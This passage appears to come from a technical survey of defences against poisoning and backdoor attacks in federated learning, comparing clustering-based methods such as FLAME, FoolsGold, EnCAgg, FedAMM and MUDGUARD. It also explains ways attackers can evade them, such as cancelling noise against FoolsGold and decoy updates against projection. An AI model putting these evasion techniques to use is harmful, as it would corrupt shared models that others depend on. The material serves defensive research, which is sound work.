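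A server with trusted data can use that data, rather than cluster size, to judge clusters. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) assumes an honest server with such a dataset and clusters participants by loss. However, a backdoored model can have a low loss on data without the trigger, and an honest participant's update may look harmful if the server's dataset lacks the kind of data that participant holds.

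### FLAME

FLAME defends against backdoors in three steps. It uses clustering to remove updates that point in an unusual direction, clips boosted updates to shorten them, and adds random noise meant to destroy what remains of the backdoor.

The server first runs HDBSCAN on cosine distances, with the minimum cluster size set to just over half of the participants. Only one cluster can then form, and the server rejects every update outside it. This is meant to stop two attacks that can defeat a fixed number of clusters. Attackers may plant several different backdoors at once, so that there are more kinds of update than clusters. One attacker may also send a decoy. If one of the three attackers in the example sends (−5, −5), two-means puts that update in its own cluster and groups the other two attackers with the honest participants.

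The large minimum cluster size can also make FLAME reject honest updates. With ten participants, the cluster needs at least six members, so the five common updates can't form one alone. The poisoned group is the nearest one that can complete it. FLAME's clustering step would therefore accept the five common and three poisoned updates and reject the two with rare data, just like two-means. The method assumes an honest majority, and seven of the ten participants here are honest. But the clustering works as intended only if more than half of all participants are honest and also send similar updates.

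In the second step, the server measures the length of each participant's update, meaning how far their model has moved from the shared model, and takes the median, $S$. It then clips every accepted update longer than $S$ to that length. The median includes rejected updates so that it stays within the range of honest lengths even if the clustering has gone wrong. In the example, clipping shortens the poisoned updates only from 1.20 to about 1.01, the value of $S$. If the attackers had tripled their updates, clipping would have shortened them from 3.6 to the same length.

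Finally, the server adds normally distributed noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, where they limit how much a small change in the training data can alter the probabilities of different results. Smaller values require more noise. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues argue that a model with enough of this protection can't contain a backdoor, because it would behave nearly the same without the poisoned examples. For linear models, they prove that clustering and clipping reduce the necessary noise, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

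One of these experiments shows why FLAME needs all three steps. The model detected intrusions in network traffic, and 40 of 100 participants were malicious. Noise alone could eliminate the backdoor, but the amount needed reduced accuracy to 54.2 percent. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise eliminated it, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The clustering doesn't have to catch every attacker, as long as those it misses have little effect on the model.

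FLAME compares individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation would hide, so it also has a version with two servers that must not collude. Each participant splits its parameters into two shares and sends one to each server, and the servers compute the result together without seeing any complete update. HDBSCAN takes too much computation to run this way, so this version approximates it with DBSCAN.

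### ZeKoC

*Zero Knowledge Clustering Based Adversarial Mitigation in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2021) proposes ZeKoC, a defence for federations of connected devices and cyber-physical systems. The same four researchers also studied multi-party targeted poisoning.

ZeKoC is a clustering method, and the "zero knowledge" in its name appears to refer to the server's lack of access to training samples. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the defence as an unsupervised problem, in which the server must group the participants' weights (model parameters) without examples labelled honest or malicious. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses the term in this cryptographic sense, combining such proofs with a ledger for federated learning.

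The server splits and merges clusters automatically, then uses them to select and combine weights. The abstract doesn't give the criteria for splitting or merging. In the example, two-means produced a mixed cluster of eight updates, with the poisoned ones 0.57 from the centre. A server that splits any cluster with a member more than 0.5 from its centre would separate the poisoned updates from the common ones. The new centres would be 0.91 apart, so if the server also merged clusters less than 1 apart, it would put them back together. An automatic method doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, but it still depends on a rule for when two groups are different enough to keep apart.

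Selecting clusters is harder than forming them when the server has no data. Splitting the mixed cluster in the example would leave the server with groups of five, three and two. To keep the groups of five and two but reject the group of three, the server would need information beyond their sizes and positions in that round. The abstract doesn't describe what information ZeKoC uses, so we can't tell from it whether ZeKoC would keep honest participants with rare data.

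Chen and colleagues also report a theoretical guarantee that training with ZeKoC converges, meaning that it settles down. A model can converge and still contain a backdoor or fail to learn rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable, so ZeKoC's guarantee must either allow some remaining error or assume more than they did about the participants, the attackers or the model. The ZeKoC abstract doesn't state the guarantee's conditions.

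Chen and colleagues say that ZeKoC mitigated "general attacks" and outperformed the best existing methods in experiments on non-IID data. The abstract doesn't name the datasets, the attacks or the competing methods, and gives no success rates. It is therefore weak evidence that ZeKoC works against targeted attacks, and no evidence that it would withstand attackers who know its splitting and merging rules.

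### FoolsGold and the suspicion of similar updates

FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues' defence, treats similarity between updates as a sign of poisoning, whereas defences usually treat it as a sign of honesty. Fake participants, or Sybils, share an aim and so should send similar updates round after round, while honest participants should differ because each has its own data. FoolsGold therefore reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar, and it doesn't need an honest majority.

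For each participant $i$, the server adds up all past updates to get a history $H_i$. It then calculates the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every pair of histories, which is one minus their cosine distance. Let $v_i$ be participant $i$'s highest similarity to anyone else. An honest participant may happen to resemble a Sybil, so the server "pardons" the less suspicious member of each pair. If $v_j > v_i$, it replaces $s_{ij}$ with

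$$s_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j} .$$

Participant $i$'s preliminary weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all these weights by the largest, so at least one participant keeps full influence. It then pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. At the standard setting, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest participant's highest similarity is 0.40, with one of the Sybils. Pardoning lowers the 0.40 to $0.40 \times 0.40/0.98$, or 0.16. Subtracting each participant's highest similarity from 1 then gives preliminary weights of 0.84 for the honest participant and 0.02 for each Sybil. The final weights are 1 for the honest participant and 0 for each Sybil.

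Fung and colleagues tested an undefended federation in which ten honest participants each held images of one handwritten digit and attackers relabelled ones as sevens. The model misread 35.9 percent of ones as sevens with one attacker and 96.2 percent with two, because only one honest participant held any ones. The FoolsGold defence prevented the same attack even with 990 Sybils against ten honest participants. In a separate test with five Sybils, the attack's success rate stayed below 1 percent for digits and faces, whether participants' data were alike or different.

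A single attacker is much harder for FoolsGold to stop, because no other participant is sending similar poisoned updates. In one test with a single attacker, the defence penalised an honest participant for apparent collusion. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils acting at the same time, which neither method could do alone.

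FoolsGold would also do badly on the ten updates in the example, because the five common participants look exactly like a group of Sybils. It needs honest participants' updates to differ, unlike a defence that accepts the largest cluster, which needs most of them to be similar. Tests by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues fit this. FoolsGold stopped a disguised backdoor in a word predictor trained on different Reddit users' posts, but the backdoor succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 images assigned to participants at random. It also succeeded every time on network traffic from different devices, so similar data can't explain all of FoolsGold's failures.

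### Defeating FoolsGold with noise

Sybils can make their updates look different without weakening the attack. For example, one can send $a + \zeta$ and another $a - \zeta$, where $a$ is the poisoned update and $\zeta$ is a noise vector. The noise cancels in the sum, so if both updates have full weight, the model moves exactly as it would without noise. If the model in the example had a third parameter with no effect on its predictions, two attackers could send (0.9, −0.8, 3) and (0.9, −0.8, −3). These updates have a cosine similarity of −0.72, although they are identical in the two parameters that affect predictions.

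Fung and colleagues anticipated this attack and tested it with two Sybils on handwritten digits. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters but failed when it compared only the most important tenth, which the server can identify from the size of the parameters in the output layer. When FoolsGold compared as few as 1 percent of the parameters, honest participants also began to look alike and accuracy fell.

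Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues extended the attack to groups of four in *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*. The four attackers use two perpendicular noise vectors and their negatives, one each, so no two attackers' noise points in a similar direction. Each attacker replaces the least important 10 percent of the values in its update with this noise. The noise is multiplied by the average magnitude of the values in the update and by a noise scale, which controls how strongly the noise dominates.

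In a test with 40 participants and IID data, 12 attackers relabelled ones as sevens. Their attack failed against FoolsGold at a noise scale of 10, but at 100 the model's accuracy on ones fell to zero. With enough noise, the honest participants become the most similar group, so FoolsGold reduces their weight and the model learns mainly from the attackers.

Siriwardhana and colleagues repaired the defence with a simple clustering step. The server calculates the average magnitude of the values in each update and uses it to divide the participants into two clusters. It then averages these magnitudes within each cluster and divides the higher mean by the lower. If the ratio reaches a threshold $K$, the server removes the cluster with the larger values. Otherwise, it uses FoolsGold. The table shows their results with 12 attackers and 20 runs per setting.

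| Noise scale | Attack succeeds against FoolsGold | Average iterations until accuracy on ones reaches zero | Repair succeeds, $K = 1.5$ | Repair succeeds, $K = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 168 | 100% | 85% |
| 90 | 95% | 115 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 53 | 100% | 5% |
| 110 | 100% | 36 | 100% | 15% |

The repair worked every time with a threshold of 1.5 or less, and accuracy on ones stayed at about 94 to 95 percent in nearly all settings. The failures at $K = 2$ are puzzling because, by the published formula, noise at a scale of 100 should multiply the average magnitude of a poisoned update by roughly nine, putting it well above either threshold. The noise in the experiments may have been weaker than the formula implies.

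Siriwardhana and colleagues do not report testing the attack against FoolsGold with its filter for important parameters. They argue that attackers could add noise to important parameters too, though this would weaken the attack somewhat, and that the server would need data to identify those parameters. But Fung and colleagues' filter doesn't need data, and it discounts the unimportant parameters that this attack fills with noise.

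The repair would probably be harder to use with non-IID data, because honest participants may send updates of different sizes and a threshold of 1.5 could remove the participants with the largest ones. Even with IID data and no noise, a threshold of 1.1 increased training under label flipping from about 68 iterations to 107. Attackers who know about the repair could also shrink their noisy updates to match the average magnitude of honest ones. This wouldn't change the noisy updates' cosine similarity, so FoolsGold would still favour them, although each poisoned update would move the model less.

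## How do recent methods avoid rejecting honest participants with unusual data?

A clustering defence that treats the largest group as honest can reject honest participants with rare data. Newer methods give the server other evidence, such as a few participants it knows to be honest or a trusted dataset. In published tests, these methods often work even when most participants are malicious, but they are less effective at protecting honest participants with unusual data.

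### Known honest participants

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for a server that knows at least two participants are honest. For example, a consortium of hospitals might vouch for its founding members. The study's attackers can poison one round and behave honestly in the next, so the server can't assume a fixed number of poisoned updates.

The server first uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which that round's updates vary most. If poisoned updates all differ from honest ones in the same way, that difference should account for much of the variation and remain visible in two dimensions.

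Next, the server chooses a radius for DBSCAN, the algorithm that finds dense groups. With $k$ known honest participants, there are $k(k-1)/2$ distances between pairs of them. The server sorts these distances from shortest to longest and uses

$$\varepsilon = d_{(\lceil r\,k(k-1)/2 \rceil)}, \qquad r = 0.2 ,$$

which is the distance a fifth of the way up the list. Five known participants give ten distances, and the radius is the second shortest. Two known participants give only one distance, so the server has no choice. Because the server measures the radius again in every round, it adjusts as honest updates change during training.

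DBSCAN then groups the updates into clusters of at least five. The server trusts the cluster that contains the two known participants whose distance set the radius. If both are outliers, it normally trusts the cluster whose centre is closest to them. Attackers could try to connect a harmful update to the honest cluster through a chain of updates, each within the radius of the next. To prevent this, the server keeps only cluster members within three radii of a known honest participant. It discards the other clusters but keeps the outliers for now, since they may come from honest participants with unusual data.

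The last steps are meant to recover these participants. The server projects the remaining updates onto two dimensions again, and a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. DBSCAN then runs again on both the real and artificial points. An outlier that was slightly too far from the cluster may now be within the radius of an artificial point and join the cluster. The server then discards the artificial points and everything outside the honest cluster, and averages the full updates of the remaining participants. Each update gets the same weight, so participants can't gain influence by claiming to have more data.

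Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 20 participants on image data. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 10 or 60 percent of participants are malicious. FLGuardian, another clustering defence, compares the layers of each model separately.

| Server's rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough, 10% | Min-Max, 10% | A Little Is Enough, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
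| Plain average | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

EnCAgg was barely better than FLGuardian when 10 percent of participants were malicious, but at 60 percent it was the only method in the table that still produced a useful model. In a news recommendation test with 50 participants, its AUC, a standard ranking score where 50 is chance, fell only from 65.2 without an attack to 62.3 when 80 percent were malicious.

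The tests provide much less evidence about participants with unusual data. The paper's list of settings omits how the researchers divided the data and how many participants were known to be honest. In the news test with 10 percent of participants malicious, removing the generated points, which were designed to protect unusual participants, lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, while removing the projection lowered it by 0.7.

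In the example of ten updates, the rescue would fail if all the known honest participants had common data. The updates with rare data are 1.20 away from the common ones, and the poisoned updates are 0.91 away. The server accepts only updates within three radii of a known participant, so it needs a radius of at least 0.40 to readmit the rare data, but a radius of 0.31 is enough to admit the attackers. The neural network's training objective also favours spreading its points evenly around the cluster, so they would extend towards the attackers too.

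Knowing that a participant with rare data is honest doesn't necessarily help. If the server knows one honest participant with common data and one with rare data, the radius is 1.20 and all ten updates end up in one cluster. If it knows two with common data and one with rare data, the radius is the short distance between the two with common data. The one with rare data is then an outlier, and the server may discard its update despite knowing that it is honest. Always including the known participants would be an easy fix, but the published method falls back on them only when clustering fails.

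Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and hid their harmful changes in directions that the projection discards. With 12 of 20 participants malicious, accuracy was 94.7 percent, compared with 76.1 percent or less under the other rules. The defence probably worked because a large change shared by 12 participants becomes one of the main sources of variation, so the projection keeps it. The paper doesn't name the dataset, but the figures suggest handwritten digits.

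Attackers might get around this by using two of their number as decoys. If these two sent enormous updates in unrelated directions, those directions would take up both dimensions of the projection, and everyone else's updates would land close together. The server keeps outliers for the second projection, so the decoys would spoil that one too. The paper doesn't report a test of such decoys.

### A baseline from clean rounds

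*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) learns what honest updates look like during the first rounds of training. The server needs no trusted participants or data, but those rounds must be free of attackers. The experiments used 5, 10 or 15 such rounds.

In each clean round, the server calculates the cosine similarity between participants' gradients for the final layer and uses two-means to form two clusters. It keeps the larger, denser cluster and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within it. After the last clean round, it averages these figures to get a baseline mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. From then on, it accepts a participant with similarity score $s$ only if

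$$\frac{|s-\mu|}{\sigma} \le z ,$$

where $z$ is a fixed threshold. With $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $z = 2$, it would accept scores from 0.4 to 0.8. The rule also rejects updates that are too similar, which might catch careless Sybils, but Sameera and colleagues leave colluding attackers to future work.

The baseline probably doesn't reflect honest participants with rare data. Two-means forms two clusters even when everybody is honest, and participants with rare data are likely to be in the smaller one. The server then leaves their updates out of the shared model and the baseline, so it will tend to reject their later updates too. Sameera and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as outliers and low-quality updates, but an update can be an outlier just because nobody else has similar data.

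The label-flipping tests of GShield had 50 participants, and the server used half of them in each round. The data followed a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$. GShield and the other defences all had five rounds without attackers, after which a quarter of participants were malicious. The table shows recall on the attacked class, in percent.

| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
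|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (CIC-Darknet2020) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| Network intrusions (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield did best on all four datasets, by a wide margin on network data and a much smaller one on clothing. The paper's text gives an improvement of about 412 percent on clothing in this setting, which doesn't match its table. With 15 clean rounds instead of five, GShield's lead over FLAME on clothing shrank to 0.3 points.

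The results also vary a lot. On the first collection, FLAME's recall was 36 percent when 5 percent of participants were malicious but 75 percent when 10 percent were, although more attackers should do more damage. More clean rounds didn't always help GShield. On the same collection, with a quarter of participants malicious, its recall fell from 76.8 percent after five clean rounds to 62.3 percent after 15.

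A fixed baseline may also become outdated. Honest updates agree less as training goes on, so a similarity that was normal in round 5 may be unusual in round 80. Sameera and colleagues suggest updating the baseline during training, but an attacker could then try to shift it gradually.

### Trusted data

The method by Kritharakis and colleagues doesn't need clean rounds, but it requires a trusted dataset on the server, at least one honest participant, and all participants to take part in every round. The server measures the loss of each participant's model on the trusted data. It then uses two-means, starting from the lowest and highest losses, to divide the losses into a low and a high group, and averages the models in the low group.

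They justify this with a simplified version in which the server adopts only the model with the lowest loss. Let $f$ be the true loss over the whole population, and let $\delta$ be the most by which the loss on the server's data can differ from it. If $H$ is the set of honest participants, the new shared model satisfies

$$f(w_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} f(w_{t+1}^i) + 2\delta .$$

The model with the lowest loss on the server's data can't have a higher loss there than the honest average. Loss on that data differs from the true loss by at most $\delta$, so the chosen model's true loss is at most $2\delta$ above the honest average. An attacker's model can therefore be chosen only if it is about as accurate as the honest ones, however many attackers there are. The bound is weak when the server's data omit some kinds of input, because $\delta$ can then be large. It also doesn't rule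 out a backdoor.

In the experiments, five of ten participants became malicious in round 15 of 50. Under label flipping on handwritten digits, loss-based clustering reached 98.4 percent accuracy, compared with 49.8 percent for Multi-Krum and 36.7 percent for plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum matched loss-based clustering closely, with 65.1 percent accuracy against 64.9, but the researchers had given it the exact number of attackers.

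The attackers were fairly easy to identify because they reversed the order of all ten labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. A model trained on these labels gets every class wrong and has a very high loss. Relabelling only sevens would raise the loss much less. The trusted dataset was also large, at 4,000 to 5,000 images, compared with 5,000 or 6,000 for each participant.

These experiments used IID data, so they did not include participants with unusual data. Two-means still divides the participants into two groups when nobody is attacking, but with IID data this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 0.3 percentage points. If participants' data differed, the high-loss group could contain the same honest participants in every round. Kritharakis and colleagues leave such data to future work.

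### When most participants are malicious

Gai, Wang and colleagues, in *FedAMM*, propose a backdoor defence that doesn't rely on known honest participants, clean rounds, trusted data or an honest majority. It assumes instead that poisoned models resemble each other more than honest models do. FoolsGold uses a similar idea. The assumption is plausible when all attackers plant the same backdoor while honest participants train on different data.

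The server first compresses the models with principal component analysis, which makes the differences between them easier to measure. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, cosine distances ranged from 0 to 0.1 before compression and from 0 to 1 after.

The server then clusters the compressed models with OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN. OPTICS orders the models so that close neighbours tend to be adjacent, and records the radius needed to reach each one. A run of small radii is a cluster. In an illustration where 60 percent of the models were malicious, DBSCAN discarded many honest models as outliers, and HDBSCAN split the honest models between several clusters. OPTICS added some of the outliers to the honest cluster.

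To decide which cluster is honest, the server looks at which parameters matter most and least to each participant. It calculates the importance of parameter $n$ to participant $i$ as

$$\lvert \Delta_{i,n}\, w_{i,n} \rvert ,$$

the size of the parameter's change multiplied by its value, and lists the parameters with the highest and lowest importance. It compares these lists between participants in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of parameters that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of 100 parameters that share 60 have a Jaccard similarity of 60/140, or 0.43. Spearman correlation measures whether the shared parameters appear in the same order.

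A participant's score rises with its average similarity to the others and with its similarity to the shared model. The server keeps the cluster with the lowest score. It shortens any of that cluster's updates that are longer than the median, averages the updates, and adds noise to the layers that have changed least, where noise should do little harm to ordinary accuracy.

Gai and colleagues tested the method with 100 participants, of whom the server selected 40 in each round. The attackers' trigger was a small patch of pixels. With 80 percent of participants malicious, the backdoor succeeded at these rates:

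| Server's rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.94% | 85.08% | 97.55% |
| FLAME | 99.87% | 84.20% | 97.57% |
| FLTrust | 98.64% | 73.04% | 76.25% |
| FedAMM | 1.14% | 0.28% | 5.53% |

FedAMM's accuracy was within a percentage point of plain averaging on the first two collections and about 4 points lower on CIFAR-10. Even when 90 percent of participants were malicious, the backdoor succeeded at most 5.3 percent of the time. However, the extra analysis lengthened a CIFAR-10 training run to about 24 hours, compared with 7 for plain averaging.

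The score is better suited to a malicious majority than to a minority. Let $q$ be the share of attackers, $a$ the average similarity between two poisoned models, $b$ that between two honest ones, and $c$ that between a poisoned and an honest one. If we ignore the comparison with the shared model, a poisoned model scores higher than an honest one when

$$q\,(a-c) > (1-q)\,(b-c) .$$

When 80 percent of participants are malicious, $a-c$ has to be only a quarter of $b-c$. When 20 percent are malicious, it has to be more than four times $b-c$, because most of the models that an honest one resembles are in the round. The published formula also sums the scores in each cluster without dividing by the number of members, which gives small clusters an advantage.

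Even so, backdoors succeeded less than 5 percent of the time when 20 percent of participants were malicious. The attackers' models may have been extremely similar in these tests, or the clipping and noise may have provided much of the protection.

FedAMM also rejected many honest participants. Gai and colleagues varied the label skew until 90 percent of each class went to one group of participants. The backdoor's success rate hardly changed, but on CIFAR-10 between 16 and 20 percent of the rejected models were honest. The paper doesn't give the share of attackers for this test. If it was 60 percent, a typical round would have 24 attackers and 16 honest participants, and the server would wrongly reject about five or six of the 16. Wrongful rejections were no more common with very uneven data than with fairly even data, but the paper doesn't show whether the same participants were rejected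 each time.

The assumption that attackers resemble each other fails when they send random noise to ruin the model. With 40 percent of participants malicious, FedAMM's accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 was 75.4 percent, while FedCPA, an earlier defence that treats similar important parameters as a sign of honesty, reached 77.2 percent. Gai and colleagues attribute this to random noise not giving attackers the same important parameters. They also assume that attackers don't know the defence. Attackers who did could try different triggers or change which parameters appear important.

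### Updates the server may not read

All of these methods give the server access to individual updates, which can reveal a lot about the training data. The server can search for artificial examples that would produce the same gradients, and in some experiments this has recovered images almost pixel for pixel. Secure aggregation prevents this, but it leaves a clustering defence with only the sum of the updates. In the example of ten updates, the sum is (8.1, 0.1). The server would receive the same sum if all ten participants had sent (0.81, 0.01), so it has nothing to cluster.

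Cryptography can compare updates without revealing them, but calculations on protected numbers are slow. In a round with 100 participants and a million parameters, comparing all 4,950 pairs takes about 5 billion multiplications. The two methods below reduce this work by comparing less information, which affects which participants look alike.

*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) uses functional encryption, which reveals to the server only the result of one particular calculation on encrypted data. Here the calculation is a projection, which measures how far each layer of a participant's model extends in the direction of the same layer in the shared model. A model with 18 layers gives 18 numbers. The server clusters participants by these numbers, removes those it classifies as malicious, and combines the remaining models while they are still encrypted.

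Projection can hide an attack that moves a layer sideways. Suppose the model in the example has a single layer, which starts the round at (10, 0). The projections are then about 11 for common participants, 10.9 for attackers and 10.2 for participants with rare data. These values group the attackers with the common participants and make the honest participants with rare data look suspicious. Hiding would be harder in a model with many layers, because attackers would need to avoid standing out in all of them.

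Earlier functional encryption schemes for federated learning needed a third party to create the server's key, and they decrypted slowly. In Lu's scheme, SRFed, the participants create the key together, and a different form of encryption makes decryption faster. Lu reports that, on non-IID data, SRFed is more efficient than existing methods and more robust to label flipping and random noise.

Creating the key together may cause problems when participants drop out. Each participant contributes part of the key, including terms it shares with every other participant. These terms cancel only if everyone contributes, so one missing phone could prevent decryption unless the system can replace its part. This matters less when the participants are a few companies that are always online.

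*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses more than two servers and assumes that most of them are honest, while most participants may be malicious. As in FLAME's two-server version, each server receives only a share of each update, and a dishonest minority of servers can't reconstruct the full update.

In the faster version, participants send only the sign of each gradient value, as a 1 for positive and a 0 otherwise. The servers can then compare two participants with the operation XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If $p$ of $d$ signs differ, the cosine similarity is

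$$\frac{d-2p}{d} .$$

XOR also works on shares. A participant can split the bit 1 into the shares 0, 1 and 0, whose XOR is 1. When each server XORs its shares from two participants, the results are shares of the XOR of the participants' bits, so the servers don't need to communicate for this step.

For each participant, the servers now have a protected list of similarities to everyone in the round. They measure the distances between these lists, which takes more communication but involves far fewer numbers than the original updates. They reveal only which pairs are closer than a threshold, which is all DBSCAN requires. Homomorphic hashes, a kind of checksum that participants can add up, let them check that a dishonest server hasn't combined the wrong updates. Participants also add noise to their gradients before taking the signs. Otherwise, attackers in the same cluster as an honest participant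 could subtract their own updates from the result to recover that participant's update.

The table shows the cost per round of training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| System | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | about 24 s | 758 MB |
| MUDGUARD before optimisation | 95 s | 16,331 MB |
| MUDGUARD with signs | 48 s | 5,909 MB |

Even the faster version takes twice as long as plain federated learning and sends almost eight times as much data. That may be acceptable between data centres, but hardly on phones. In this example, the optimisation reduces time by 49 percent and communication by 64 percent, both below the ranges in the abstract.

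Using only signs stops attackers from boosting their updates, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes clustering less accurate. In the example, signs happen to group all seven honest participants together, because the common and rare updates both become (+, +) while the poisoned ones become (+, −). But the common updates change the second parameter by only 0.1. If that change were −0.1, their signs would match the attackers', and the participants with rare data would be alone again.

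MUDGUARD's servers average each cluster separately and return the result only to its members, so they don't have to decide which cluster is honest. Attackers who form their own cluster poison only their own model. Wang and colleagues report accuracy within about 0.8 percentage points of that of an undefended federation without attackers, and attack success rates of 0 to 5 percent, even when the attackers tailored their attack to MUDGUARD.

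An honest participant with unusual data can still end up as an outlier or in a very small cluster. The server doesn't label it malicious, but the participant loses the benefit of training with the others, and its data isn't used to train their model.

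## Does it help to give each group of participants its own model?

MUDGUARD trains a separate model for each cluster for security, but separate models can also fit participants' data better. If two hospitals need different models, a single shared model will work badly for at least one of them. Clustered federated learning therefore groups participants with similar data and trains one model per group. Honest participants with unusual data get their own model, whereas a filter would remove them.

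As with MUDGUARD, attackers in a group of their own poison only their own model. The danger is that they join an honest group.

### Splitting a group when training stalls

In *Clustered Federated Learning*, Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) start with one shared model and split the participants only if that model can't serve them all. They call participants congruent if a single model can minimise the loss on everyone's data at once, and incongruent otherwise.

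Once training settles, the individual updates show whether participants are congruent, meaning that one model can be best for all of them. Suppose the model has one parameter, whose best value is 0 for seven participants and 1 for the other three. If each participant's update is its own best value minus the current value, the shared model settles at 0.3. The seven then send −0.3 and the three send 0.7, so the updates cancel out even though 0.3 is not the best value for any participant. If the participants were congruent, every update would shrink to zero.

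The server therefore considers splitting a group $c$ only when

$$\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \Delta_i \Bigr\rVert < \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{i \in c} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert > \varepsilon_2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are thresholds. In the earlier example of ten updates, the mean update has length 0.81, so the server would go on training for now.

To split a group, the server calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of updates. It then divides the participants into two subgroups so that the highest similarity between any two participants in different subgroups is as low as possible. It can do this by starting with each participant alone and joining the most similar participants until two subgroups remain. In the one-parameter case, the similarity is 1 within each subgroup and −1 between them. The server rejects the split if the subgroups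 are too similar given the noise it expects in the updates. Otherwise, it trains each subgroup separately and repeats the test.

Sattler and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants in four groups, each with the ten class labels scrambled differently. The shared model stalled at about 20 percent accuracy. After the method split the participants in rounds 50, 100 and 150, accuracy was close to 60 percent. The gain was smaller in a more natural test, where each participant held news articles on one of four topics and the model predicted the next word. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from about 43 to below 36, while a single model trained for as long stayed at 42.

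The rule treats honest participants with rare data better than most filters do. In a test with two participants, one held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. A single model could still learn both sets, so their updates shrank together and the server had no reason to separate them. When the participants instead disagreed about labels, the larger update stopped shrinking and even grew.

### Isolating attackers

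Sattler and colleagues list attackers as a special case of incongruence. In some of their tests, which look just like label flipping, one group of participants swaps the labels of two digits, such as 1 and 7, and other groups swap other pairs. The first split was correct even when each participant held only 20 images, though on CIFAR-10 each needed about 500.

Fraunhofer HHI, the institute where Sattler and Samek worked, claims on its page *Federated Learning* that the method reliably detects Byzantine participants and removes them from training by placing them in different clusters. The page gives no figures for this.

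Even if grouping separates the attackers from the other participants, the server does not know which group is theirs. It could keep only the larger group, and *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found this kind of defence more robust than other aggregation rules in some cases. But the server would then be filtering out participants again rather than giving each group its own model.

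A backdoor could also go undetected by Sattler and colleagues' splitting rule. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, a large enough model can fit both the honest data and the poisoned examples. The attackers and the honest participants are then congruent, so all their updates can shrink to zero without the server splitting the group, and everyone receives the backdoored model. Label flipping is easier to isolate because it contradicts honest data, but honest participants still use the poisoned model until training has settled and the server splits the group.

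### Letting participants choose their model

The Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm, or IFCA, leaves the sorting to the participants. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, have the server start with $k$ different models and send all of them to the selected participants in every round. Participant $i$ measures the loss $F_i$ of each model on its own data and picks the best:

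$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\min_{j}\, F_i(\theta_j) ,$$

where $\theta_j$ are the parameters of model $j$. The participant trains this model and returns the result along with its choice. The server then averages the results separately for each model. As the models specialise, participants with similar data should increasingly choose the same one.

The server has to choose $k$ in advance, and the models need a good starting point. For linear models, Ghosh, Yin and colleagues proved that if each model starts within a quarter of the smallest distance between the groups' true models, its error roughly halves every round until it reaches a floor set by noise and the amount of data. In their experiments, random starting points also worked if the researchers restarted training several times. IFCA outperformed the methods they compared it with by 5 to 8 percent on image tasks.

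A wrong $k$ can do a lot of harm. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) compared IFCA with a method that doesn't need the number of groups. The two performed about equally well on data with two groups, but IFCA was much worse on data with five groups when $k$ was set to two. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) chooses $k$ by first clustering participants by the similarity of their data. The IFCA loop then runs as before.

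IFCA has no protection against a participant that lies about which model it chose. An attacker can name any model, regardless of its own data, and it receives a copy of every group's model, which it can use to prepare its attack. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) keeps IFCA's training loop but replaces averaging with the robust rules of Yin and colleagues, which can limit the influence of attackers when they are a minority in a group.

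### A guarantee with groups and attackers

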